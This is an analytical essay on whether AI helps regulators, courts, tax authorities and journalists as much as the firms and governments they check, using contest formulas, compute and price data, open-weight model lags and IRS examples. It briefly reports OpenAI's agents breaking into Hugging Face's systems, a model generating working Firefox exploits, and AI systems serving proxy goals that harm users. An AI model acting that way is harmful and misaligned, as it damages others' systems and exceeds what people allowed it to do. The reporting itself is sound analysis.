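# Whether AI strengthens the checks on companies and governments as much as it strengthens companies and governments

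## What a check does and how to tell whether it keeps pace

In politics and law, a check is an institution or person able to detect, contest or punish what a company or government does. Regulators, courts, tax authorities, auditors and newspapers all act as checks, and so does a customer who disputes a bill. The checked party is the company or government that a check is meant to restrain. Both sides now use artificial intelligence (AI), above all the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT. These models read and write text and can carry out long tasks on a computer. A company can use one to prepare its accounts, and a tax inspector can use one to read them. If AI helps the company more than the inspector, the inspector may work faster than before and still become less able to check the company.

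The idea that power needs an opposing power is centuries old. The Federalist Papers, essays that defended the proposed US constitution in the 1780s, said that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The economist John Kenneth Galbraith applied the idea to business in *American Capitalism* (1952). He agreed with Friedrich Hayek that the price system works only where firms compete and cannot set prices themselves, but he thought the American economy no longer worked that way. He argued that organised strength on the other side of the bargain restrained large firms, as when a trade union faced a large employer or a retail chain faced a large manufacturer. He called this countervailing power. It is relative, so a union that doubles its strength while the employer triples its own has lost countervailing power.

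### Four steps

Every check involves the same four steps: noticing a wrong, proving it, ruling on it and punishing it. If a factory dumps solvent in a river, for example, a neighbour notices the smell, an inspector takes samples and traces them to the factory, a court rules, and a bailiff collects the fine. A tax authority does most of these steps itself. A newspaper usually does only the first two and relies on prosecutors, voters or customers for the rest, so even a well-documented story can have no effect.

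The steps happen in sequence, so the chance that a wrong has consequences for the wrongdoer is the product of the chances at each step. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the whole check succeeds about 41% of the time, and a tool that made noticing perfect would raise that only to 51%. Each step's capacity also limits the whole check. A court that can hear 100 cases a year will deliver 100 judgments whether it receives 100 good complaints or 500. A bottleneck is a step that limits the gain of the whole process because AI does not speed it up.

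A check is most likely to fall behind at the deciding step, because people are least willing to hand that step to a machine. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on how AI shifts power among states, companies and AI systems, describes a general risk that once information processing outpaces human deliberation, public institutions may end up reacting to an agenda that others have set. How far this has happened has to be examined separately for each kind of check.

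### Power and access

Writers on AI and democracy disagree about whether it favours the powerful or the people who check them. *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, treats AI as "a power magnifying technology", as Sanders put it in an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*. He said AI carries out one person's command with more speed, scale, scope and sophistication than that person could alone. Both powerful and powerless people can benefit, he said, but the powerful have many advantages in getting the most out of it. For example, colleagues of his in Massachusetts use AI to help groups of people agree on policy proposals, while in the United Arab Emirates the ruler of Dubai has promised to use it for a "comprehensive legislative plan" covering local and federal law. No future version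 of ChatGPT would let Sanders do what the ruler has promised, because Sanders has no authority to make law and AI can only magnify the authority a person already has.

A critical review, *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, quotes the book's bluntest sentence on the subject, which grants that AI lets all parties use their resources more efficiently and adds that "this especially benefits those with the most resources". The review also complains that Schneier and Sanders list products without evaluating how well they perform. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because a list of uses cannot show who gains more. The quoted sentence could mean that those with more resources get more extra work out of AI, or that AI improves their odds against those with fewer. A company with a hundred lawyers certainly gets more extra work out of a given tool than a charity with one. Whether its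 odds against the charity improve depends on the assumptions used in the formulas below.

Optimists emphasize AI's price and reach. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni collected their arguments and those of the pessimists in a GeekWire essay published just after July 4, 2026. Daphne Koller, who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, argues that AI makes "powerful reasoning" abundant, as dams and the grid once did for electricity, so anyone who can frame the right question can get judgment that only credentialed specialists used to sell. In *Superagency*, Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato argue that AI increases individual agency so widely that the real danger is democracies leaving its development to worse governments. Etzioni also cites an experiment in support of the optimists. When a large American firm gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant, productivity rose 15% on average,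 and most of the gain went to the newest and least skilled workers.

That result is weak evidence that AI strengthens checks, because the workers in the study were colleagues doing the same job with the same tool. The weaker and stronger sides of a dispute, such as a tenant and a landlord's law firm, are opponents who do different jobs with different tools.

Etzioni points out that the pessimists argue about who controls AI and the optimists about who gets to use it. Both camps can be right, because power over AI and access to AI are different things. He compares AI to Koller's dam, where a few turbines generate the power and everyone can plug into the grid. Anyone can rent a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time, for about $20 a month, but half a dozen companies own the models and the data centres. He asks whether power or access is growing faster, and leaves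 the question open. The printing press widened access when it broke Rome's monopoly on scripture, but four centuries later it concentrated power in Hearst's newspaper empire.

Cheap access to AI improves a check's position only if it helps the check more than it helps the company or government it is meant to check. A company can buy the same subscription as the customer who is suing it, so access at equal prices is at best a reason to expect that neither side will gain on the other.

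A third worry is that an AI system can do exactly what the organisation running it intends and still do harm, if the organisation's goals conflict with those of everyone else. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Full-Stack Alignment*, and their main example is a social platform. Users want meaningful connection, but the platform measures that wish as daily active users, advertisers buy it as impressions, and it reaches the market as quarterly revenue. A recommendation system that serves the platform faithfully therefore keeps people scrolling. They expect the same of trading programs that follow the letter of financial rules but exploit loopholes that defeat their purpose.

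On this account, a company that gains from breaking a rule will get an AI that is good at breaking it, even if nothing malfunctions. It seems to follow that checks have the same problem. An agency that rewards its staff for the number of cases they close would use AI to close more easy ones. Edelman and colleagues propose a structured way of representing human values that AI systems and institutions could share. They describe this remedy as "still mostly theoretical", but their diagnosis does not depend on it.

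### Three formulas

To say which side gains, one needs some way of turning "AI helps both" into odds. Economists have a branch of theory for this, the theory of contests, which covers lawsuits, lobbying, elections and wars alike. Each side spends effort, and a formula turns the two efforts into a chance of winning. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, a survey of such formulas, include a version that gives each side its own effectiveness factor, and they note that economists have applied variants of it to litigation. With the factors read as the effect of AI, it is:

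p = aC / (aC + bP)

Here p is the chance that the check succeeds, C is the check's resources (money or hours of staff time), and P is the checked party's resources. The AI multipliers, a and b, are how many times more work each party gets done with AI than without it at the same cost. Before AI, a and b are both 1, so an agency with 1 million to spend against a firm with 3 million has a 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, chance of success.

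If AI triples the work of both, the agency's chance is 3/(3 + 9), still 25%. When AI multiplies both sides by the same factor, the amplification is symmetric. Under this formula, both sides then produce more paperwork but the odds stay the same, as in an arms race. When AI multiplies one side more than the other, the amplification is asymmetric, and its effect on the odds depends only on the ratio of b to a.

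Anyone who uses a Tullock contest formula is assuming that equal multipliers are neutral, not discovering it. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists the three conditions that single out this family of formulas, which economists name after Gordon Tullock. First, a contestant's chance must rise with its own effort and fall with anyone else's. Second, the choice between two contestants must not depend on a third. Third, nobody's chance may change if everyone scales up effort by the same factor, which is the neutrality assumption.

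Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative formula in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' resources instead of their ratio. If an agency has 80 units of resources, a firm has 100, and the constant for how sharply the odds respond is 0.02, one of the values he plotted, the agency's chance of success is about 40%. If both sides' resources triple, the gap grows from 20 units to 60 and the agency's chance drops to about 23%. Under the ratio formula, its chance would be 44% in both cases. If Hirshleifer's formula is right, Schneier and Sanders are right even when everyone gets the same tool and benefits equally from it.

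Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suits contests under near-ideal conditions, with full information, and the difference version suits contests where information is poor and the loser can retreat. He wrote mainly about armies, and though he said the same distinction applies to lawsuits, he gave no data on them. A regulator investigating a firm that holds all the records is much closer to having poor information than full information, which is some reason to distrust the reassuring answer.

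In one further variant, by contrast, equal multipliers help the check. Jia and colleagues describe a formula that adds a constant to the bottom of the fraction, so that sometimes neither side wins. If the agency, the firm and the constant all stand at 100, each side wins a third of the time and a third of cases go unresolved. If both sides triple, each wins 43% of the time and only 14% of cases go unresolved. This helps the agency because an unresolved case is effectively a win for the firm. The variant would fit an agency that mostly drops cases for lack of time and could finish them with AI.

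The second formula gives the multiplier itself. It comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl used the idea in 1967 to show why adding processors speeds a program up less than one would hope:

multiplier = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The share of the work that AI can do is s, measured in the time the work used to take, and k is the speed-up on that share. Suppose a case takes an investigator 100 hours and AI can do 40 of them ten times faster, so s is 0.4 and k is 10. Those 40 hours become 4, and the case now takes 64 hours. The multiplier is 100/64, or about 1.6. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 60 hours would remain, so the multiplier could not exceed 100/60, or about 1.67.

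The third formula is the usual rule in the economics of law enforcement. Deterrence, meaning compliance that results because the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking a rule, holds while

p × penalty > gain

This assumes a firm that calculates, roughly knows its odds and cares only about money. Many firms obey the law for other reasons, and some break it without calculating. The rule is most useful for large, repeated, deliberate violations, where the most is at stake.

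### An invented example

These made-up numbers show how the formulas work together. An agency and a firm have equal resources, so before AI the agency wins half its cases. The penalty is 50 million, and the firm would gain 10 million by breaking the rule. The expected penalty is 25 million, so the firm complies.

Then both adopt the same AI, which does its share of the work ten times as fast. The firm can give it 80% of the work. The agency can give it only 40%, perhaps because inspections have to happen on site or the law requires an official to read the file. The firm's multiplier is 1/(0.2 + 0.08), about 3.6. The agency's is 1/(0.6 + 0.04), about 1.6. The agency's chance falls from 50% to about 30%.

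The expected penalty is now 30% of 50 million, or about 15 million, which still deters a violation worth 10 million to the firm. So a check can weaken considerably and still work. But a violation worth 20 million is now profitable, which it wasn't before AI, when the expected penalty was 25 million. To get back to even odds, the agency would need about 2.3 times the firm's budget.

The agency could catch up more cheaply by raising the share of its work that AI can do. At 80%, it would be level with the firm again. If the shares stayed the same, faster AI would lower the agency's chance only a little further. Even with infinitely fast AI, the multipliers would be 5 for the firm and 1.67 for the agency, and the agency's chance would settle at 25%. In this example, the agency is held back by the 60% of its work that AI cannot do, and some of that limit comes from laws and habits that a government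 can change.

The result depends on how closely the outcome follows the resources. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study in game theory, uses a success formula with an exponent on each side's resources. An exponent above 1 rewards the richer side, and one below 1 rewards the poorer side. Jia and colleagues interpret a low exponent as a "noisy" contest, where effort counts for little, and as the exponent nears zero the contest becomes a lottery. In a legal dispute, the exponent would probably be low if a judge ignores the volume of filings and high if an office gives up when it has too much to read. If the exponent applies to the work each side gets done, the example comes out as follows.

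| The invented example, with one change at a time | Agency's chance | Expected penalty | Deterred from a gain of 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 25 million | Yes |
| As described (exponent 1) | 30% | 15 million | Yes |
| Agency uses no AI at all | 22% | 11 million | Yes, barely |
| Exponent 0.5 | 40% | 20 million | Yes |
| Exponent 2 | 16% | 8 million | No |

With an exponent of 2, the firm breaks the rule. An agency that uses some AI under an exponent of 2 is worse off than one that uses none under an exponent of 1, so how a court or office turns work into decisions can matter more than whether it uses AI.

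### What the formulas leave out

Someone chooses a public agency's resources C, though the first formula treats both C and P as given. Schneier makes this point about American taxes in *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview he and Sanders gave to Big Think. He said that AI can both find and commit tax fraud, and that the rich get more fraud out of it. But Congress chose to underfund the tax service, a decision he attributes to campaign donations, and technology can't fix that. A legislature can therefore cancel any multiplier a by cutting C.

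Hirshleifer's paper uses a small model to show how one side can give up. Two opponents compete for a prize that one values at 400 and the other at 100, and each chooses the spending that serves it best. Under the difference formula, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing, because it has a 7% chance of winning without spending and fighting would cost it more than it gained. A firm facing a ruinous fine and an agency whose staff gain nothing from winning are in a roughly similar position, and better tools alone do not give the agency more reason to win.

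The formulas also cover only a single case, while AI can change the number of violations. In the invented example, suppose the agency can bring ten cases a year against ten violations, by ten firms that each defend themselves with the same resources. If AI makes the violation so easy that twenty firms commit it, half of them face no case. The chance of a penalty drops from 30% to 15%, the expected penalty is under 8 million, and deterrence fails although the agency's odds in court have not changed. The agency could use its own multiplier to bring more cases instead of better ones. It would then reach about sixteen of the twenty firms, win 22% of those cases, and bring the expected penalty to 8.5 million, which is still too little. Once breaking the rule is profitable, more firms will break it, and the agency will reach a smaller share of them.

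A check also has to act in time. Edelman and colleagues note that democratic feedback and regulation take years or decades to work. They imagine a powerful company whose AI secures the permits for an infrastructure project that displaces many people before they can respond through democratic means. Those people might have excellent odds in court, but they would already have lost their homes.

The formulas also do not cover checks that consist of people refusing to help. For example, a government needs officials to carry out its orders, and they can refuse, but automation might make those officials unnecessary.

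Finally, the multiplier compares work done with AI to work done without it, so it has no meaning for a task that nobody could do before. Schneier gives the example of spying. Phones already let a government track everyone's location, but it still needed people to listen to the conversations, and it could never hire enough. AI can listen to all of them. Checks gain new abilities too. Massachusetts legislators file about 8,000 bills a year, more than a small advocacy group could read, and Sanders works on a project that uses AI to collect and explain them. Any multiplier for that work would be an invented number, because the group could not read most of the bills before.

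## Capital, data and compute

How much a person or organization gains from AI depends heavily on what they can buy and what records they can give the model to read. Companies usually start with more money, data and computing power than the people who check them. This advantage lasts only if the poorer side has no other way to get the same resources. So for each resource, it matters who has it now, how others can get it, and how long that takes.

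### Who owns the compute

Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models, and a few companies own most of it. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together hold just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

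OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Epoch expects OpenAI and Anthropic's share to keep growing in 2026.

A newspaper or a county court can also rent compute, in much smaller amounts, and does not need to train a model. So for most checks, the price of renting a given ability matters more than who owns the data centres. The owners still have an advantage, because they can raise prices or refuse customers.

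### What a fixed ability costs

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI measured how fast the price fell for matching each of a series of milestones reached by leading models. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the milestones, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

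In that data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and got 33% of the science questions right. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 got 53% right for 12 cents per million tokens, about a three-hundredth of the price. But GPT-4's score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, since each question has four possible answers.

Price per token makes newer models look cheaper to use than they are, because many of them write out long reasoning before they answer and so use more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the tokens each model used on a whole test by the going price. It found that the cost of reaching a given score on science and mathematics questions fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year between April 2024 and November 2025. For software engineering, it had only 13 data points on the best-value models, too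 few to rule out that the price hadn't fallen at all. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 headline that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller fall in price, about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. He used a price index for the whole market in text and code, adjusted for the ability of the models on sale. The uncertainty range is about 10% to 59% a year, and the index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. He also could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task.

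Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different models. Gundlach and colleagues look mainly at the models that offer the most for the money, while Zhu averages over cheap and expensive models. Someone who needs a letter read and a reply drafted can use the cheapest model, so the estimates of a faster fall in prices are closer to that person's experience. But Zhu also finds months in 2026 when prices were flat, so the fall may not continue at the same pace.

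Zhu's paper also finds that the list price of any one model fell only about 7% a year. The rest of the fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price, and half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, with the arrival of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini. A buyer therefore has to switch models to benefit. At Zhu's rates, an agency that kept one model for three years would end up paying about 81% of the original list price, while one that kept switching would pay about 22% for the same ability. Slow purchasing rules could therefore hold an agency back more than a small budget does.

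### What the best costs

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on their tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This can happen even as the price per token falls. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many, the best score costs 10 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues cite the extreme case of OpenAI's o3 model, which cost about $3,000 per task on a reasoning test in late 2024. They warn that if this continues, access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets.

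Redwood Research, an AI safety group, instead attributes the rising bills to models completing longer tasks, which would also cost more with human staff. On tasks of the length that a frontier model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and that percentage hasn't risen as models have improved.

Suppose a task would take a professional 16 hours at $100 an hour. The professional would cost $1,600, while the model would cost about $48 per attempt and fail half the time. Two attempts cost less than $100, though someone still has to find out which attempts failed. An agency that employs investigators can easily afford this. So can a tenant in the one dispute that threatens her home, but she couldn't do it every week. If Redwood is right, the price of frontier AI excludes far fewer of the checks on companies and governments than Gundlach and colleagues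 fear, and the cost of verifying the output could matter more than the cost of producing it.

### The lag of open-weight models

Instead of renting a strong model, anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight one, meaning a model whose developer has published its trained parameters. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, but the difference is too small to show much about whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

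In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a separate estimate for hacking skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Models attempted 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, five times each. They also had to break into simulated networks step by step. One of these attacks, on a corporate network, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

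On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these tests.

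The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost 28 cents. These comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, but a user's real costs would depend on the hardware.

Open weights have a benefit beyond price for institutions that check companies and governments. AISI points out that users can host the model themselves without sending anything back to its developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw it. A tax office could therefore read confidential returns without sending them to a technology company, and a newspaper investigating an AI company could do its research without using that company's product. The hardware can also be modest. *Open-weight models*, a collection of Epoch AI's findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a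 consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, used one of them, GLM-5.2, to help fight back when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks he overstates the case, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A charity or a small regulator is more like the hospital, because it can download a new model on the day of release and still take a year to start using it.

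### Why four months may be too optimistic

The lag between open and closed models can be measured in months only for a level of performance that open models have already matched. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month figure is correct, but it doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach 60.

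AISI has the same reservation about its estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI's testing began, and the estimate doesn't predict when open models will make similar jumps. The evidence since then is mixed. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that the two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

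Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, looked better still. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on its own cyber index. Epoch's figure is probably the better guide, because an index that combines several tests is harder to top than a single test.

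Some models also aren't for sale to everyone. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted the full hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, to a small group of testers, according to another Axios report, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The Chinese developer Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 at first only to selected security partners in controlled environments, Axios reported in August.

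These restrictions are reasonable, because a model that finds flaws in software can also help a criminal exploit them. They affect few checks directly, since tax inspectors and court clerks, for example, don't need hacking tools. But a regulator that inspects the security of banks or hospitals does, and the developer decides whether it gets them. The developer's own staff can also use a model before anyone else can, so the lag between public releases understates how far a check trails the developer. This is a particular problem for anyone auditing an AI company.

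### What money adds

The largest technology companies are spending far more than any check on them can. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital investment for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a count that Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Most of this money builds data centres, and the companies rent out much of the capacity, in part to the people who check them. Very little goes on fighting regulators. The spending protects the companies' position as owners of computing capacity, but it doesn't in itself give them an advantage in a particular lawsuit.

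For that kind of advantage, a more useful measure is how far ahead a bigger AI budget puts a user. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this roughly for one set of competition mathematics problems. A model that cost 10 cents to run on the test did about as well as one that had cost a dollar three months earlier, so spending ten times as much bought a lead of about three months. Money counted for more on the science questions, where the best scores kept rising but the scores of models below a fixed price had levelled off.

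Money can also buy more attempts with the same model, but AISI's tests on simulated networks suggest that extra spending on a weaker model has limits. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled even though it had tokens left. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

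Large companies seem to be quickly adopting AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks of several steps on someone's behalf. The consulting firm McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among American firms of all sizes, most of which are small, the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to US Census survey figures in an August 2026 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The two surveys ask different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit the usual pattern of large firms moving first.

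Most firms have not yet profited from adopting AI early. In McKinsey's survey, the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Reorganising work around AI takes longer than buying it, which makes a two-year lag somewhat less serious for a regulator. But the regulator will also have to reorganise its own work, usually with less freedom to do so.

### Records and the power to demand them

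The most obvious advantage companies and governments have over those who check them is data. A company can search its own emails, accounts, test results and customer records at any time and use them to adapt a model to its business. If it has many users, it can also learn from what they do. Everyone else sees what the company publishes or what the law makes it hand over.

Unlike companies, public bodies have the power to demand other people's records. A regulator can order a firm to produce documents, and a court can make one side of a lawsuit disclose them to the other. Tax authorities get much of their data without asking. Employers report wages, for example, so the authority can check the salary a worker declares, but it has no such record of cash paid to a plumber. An authority that receives returns from every firm in an industry can also compare each firm with its rivals, which the firms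 can't do themselves.

The time it took to read documents used to limit the power to demand them. Suppose a company answers a demand with 100,000 pages of 400 words each. A person who spent one minute on each page would need about 1,670 hours, most of a working year. The pages come to about 53 million tokens. Having a model read them once would have cost $2,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price, and would cost about $6.40 at Phi 4's price. A model that cheap would miss things, and an investigator would have to check whatever it flagged. Even so, at these prices, handing over more pages than an opponent has time to read is a much weaker defence.

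AI helps a regulator less with demanding records from a company. The regulator has to guess what to ask for, while the company knows what its records contain. The company can also go to court to narrow the request, or choose not to write something down in the first place. These obstacles are legal and practical, so they don't shrink as models improve. A legislature can reduce them by requiring firms to keep certain records or report them regularly.

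Journalists and customers are worse off, since they have no general power to demand a company's records. A customer in the European Union can ask a company for the personal data it holds about her, which helps in her own case but shows little about how the company treats everyone else. Journalists depend on leaks, public registers and freedom-of-information laws, which mostly cover governments. AI makes documents easier to read, but that helps both groups only after somebody has obtained the documents.

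### When a lag closes by itself

A lag of a few months matters a great deal in some situations, but hardly at all when a model only has to be good enough for the task. Once a model can reliably tell a tenant whether her landlord may deduct the cost of repainting from her deposit, it makes no difference to her that the landlord has a better model, because the answer is the same. If frontier models reach the required level in January, open-weight models reach it around May, and after that the lag is irrelevant.

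For many professional tasks the choice of model already makes little difference, at least on tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models on each test of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. But scores ranged from 60 to 90%, so even the best models get a good deal wrong. The tenant's cheap model may be almost as good as the landlord's expensive one, and neither may be good enough to rely on.

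In a direct contest, such as an auditor looking for a payment a company has hidden or two sides negotiating a settlement, each side needs to do better than the other. A better model on one side therefore raises the standard the other must meet, and the side that gets better models later is at a disadvantage for as long as the lag lasts.

The research group METR measures AI models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Redwood Research notes that this length has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, the leader in a contest can complete tasks 2^(lag/4) times as long as the follower can, with the lag in months. With a four-month lag, the leader can complete tasks twice as long. If the leader can manage 16-hour tasks and the follower 8-hour tasks, a year later they can manage 128-hour and 64-hour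 tasks. The ratio is still two, but the difference has grown from 8 hours to 64.

| Estimate of the open-weight lag | Ability | Lag | Leader's task length, as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | 2 |
| AISI, models of early to mid 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months | 2.8 to 5.7 |
| AISI, models of 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | 2 to 3.4 |
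| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | 2.8 to 3.4 |

The last column assumes that hacking ability improves at the same pace as everything else, which may be wrong.

A model that can do longer tasks improves its user's chance of winning by raising the share of the work that AI can do, which goes into the multiplier formula. Doubling the task length doesn't double that chance. Suppose a case takes 100 hours on each side, with 40 of those hours in tasks short enough for the follower's model and 55 in tasks short enough for the leader's, and both models work ten times as fast as a person. The follower's multiplier is then about 1.56 and the leader's about 1.98. With equal budgets under the ratio formula, the follower wins about 44% of the time instead of 50%. With an exponent of 2, which gives the stronger side's advantage more weight, it wins about 38%. The lag is a handicap, but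 in this example it is a smaller one than rules that keep AI away from most of an agency's work.

The disadvantage of having a weaker model can also disappear. A legal case involves a limited amount of work, and once both sides' models can do all the parts that models are allowed to do, the stronger model no longer gives an advantage. The disadvantage persists in contests with no natural end, such as hacking, where there may always be another flaw to find, or financial markets.

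Many checks happen after the fact, which can even reverse the advantage because the checker can use a newer model. Suppose a company uses the best model of 2026 to design a tax scheme, and two years later an auditor examines the accounts with an open-weight model four months behind the frontier. The auditor's model is 20 months newer than the company's, so at one doubling every four months it can complete tasks 32 times as long. This works only if the records survive, the law still allows a case, and the trend continues for two more years, which it may not. It doesn't help with checks that must happen immediately, such as a court deciding tomorrow whether to halt an eviction.

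Models that lag behind the best can sometimes do damage too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet shipped them to users, so the attacker needed only a model good enough to finish before the update went out. AISI sees the lag as useful because it gives defenders who have the best closed models some months to prepare. A lag protects whoever is ahead, whether that is an attacker or a defender.

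### Who gains most from the same tool

Even with equal access, two people may get very different amounts of help from the same model. GeekWire notes that in the customer-support study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, AI helped newcomers but barely helped the most experienced staff. The economist David Autor argues from such results that AI can extend expertise to workers without elite credentials. If the same pattern held for checks on companies, a first-time complainant would gain more from AI than the company's experienced lawyer.

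*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports contrary evidence from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some were given a GPT-4 adviser through WhatsApp, and the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained between 15 and 20%, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been doing badly ended up about 8 to 10% worse off than similar owners without it.

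The difference between the two jobs probably explains much of this. A support worker answers questions that thousands of customers have asked before, and the assistant can suggest replies that have worked. The Kenyan owners had to decide which problem to raise, whether the advice suited their business, and whether to spend money on it. A model helps less with those decisions, and it lets people who make them badly make more of them.

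A customer who disputes a bank charge is much like the support worker, because the dispute is common and the right letter is well known. A small charity that investigates a polluter is closer to the Kenyan shopkeepers. The comparison is only suggestive, but a charity with nobody who can tell a good lead from a bad one may follow bad advice from a $20 AI subscription and investigate the wrong factory.

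## Regulators and tax authorities

Unlike a small charity, a regulator or tax authority employs professional investigators and can back its demands for records with penalties, which it imposes itself or asks a court to impose. What AI adds to these powers is best documented at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes in the United States, because federal auditors publish detailed reports on the agency. One of these is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

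### One case from filing to appeal

Suppose a property partnership reports $2 million less profit than it made. The partners, rather than the partnership, pay tax on that profit, so each has declared too little income. The IRS receives the partnership's return and perhaps a tip from a bookkeeper who left on bad terms.

Software speeds up the processing of tax returns only if they arrive in a format it can read. In June 2025 the IRS was developing four AI projects to extract data from scanned paper forms. But because of problems with vendors, the IRS went back to processing most paper returns manually, and the National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers inside the IRS, called the goal of mostly paperless processing "unattainable" for 2026, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*.

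A model then compares the tax return with others and gives it a risk score. AI changes this step the most, because a model can score every return, while people could read only a few. In most of the IRS's compliance projects, an official looks at the score and decides whether to open an audit. Danny Werfel, a former head of the IRS, compares the technology to night-vision goggles in Sahadi's article *What are your chances of being audited* (2026).

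An auditor examining a partnership has to request ledgers, trace payments and question the partners. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* (2026) reports that AI drafts the document requests and the audit report, and the auditor corrects them. AI can also read the documents that come back. It can't make the partnership's accountants answer sooner, and someone still has to judge whether a payment labelled as a repair was actually for a partner's new kitchen.

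If the shortfall looks deliberate, criminal investigators may take over. They have a chatbot that explains cryptocurrency transactions, and contractors supply them with AI tools for building cases. GAO found that several of those tools were missing from the IRS's AI inventory. Lawyers then decide what they can prove. A risk score may explain why the IRS looked at the partnership, but it doesn't prove that anyone owes tax, so the lawyers need ledgers and witnesses.

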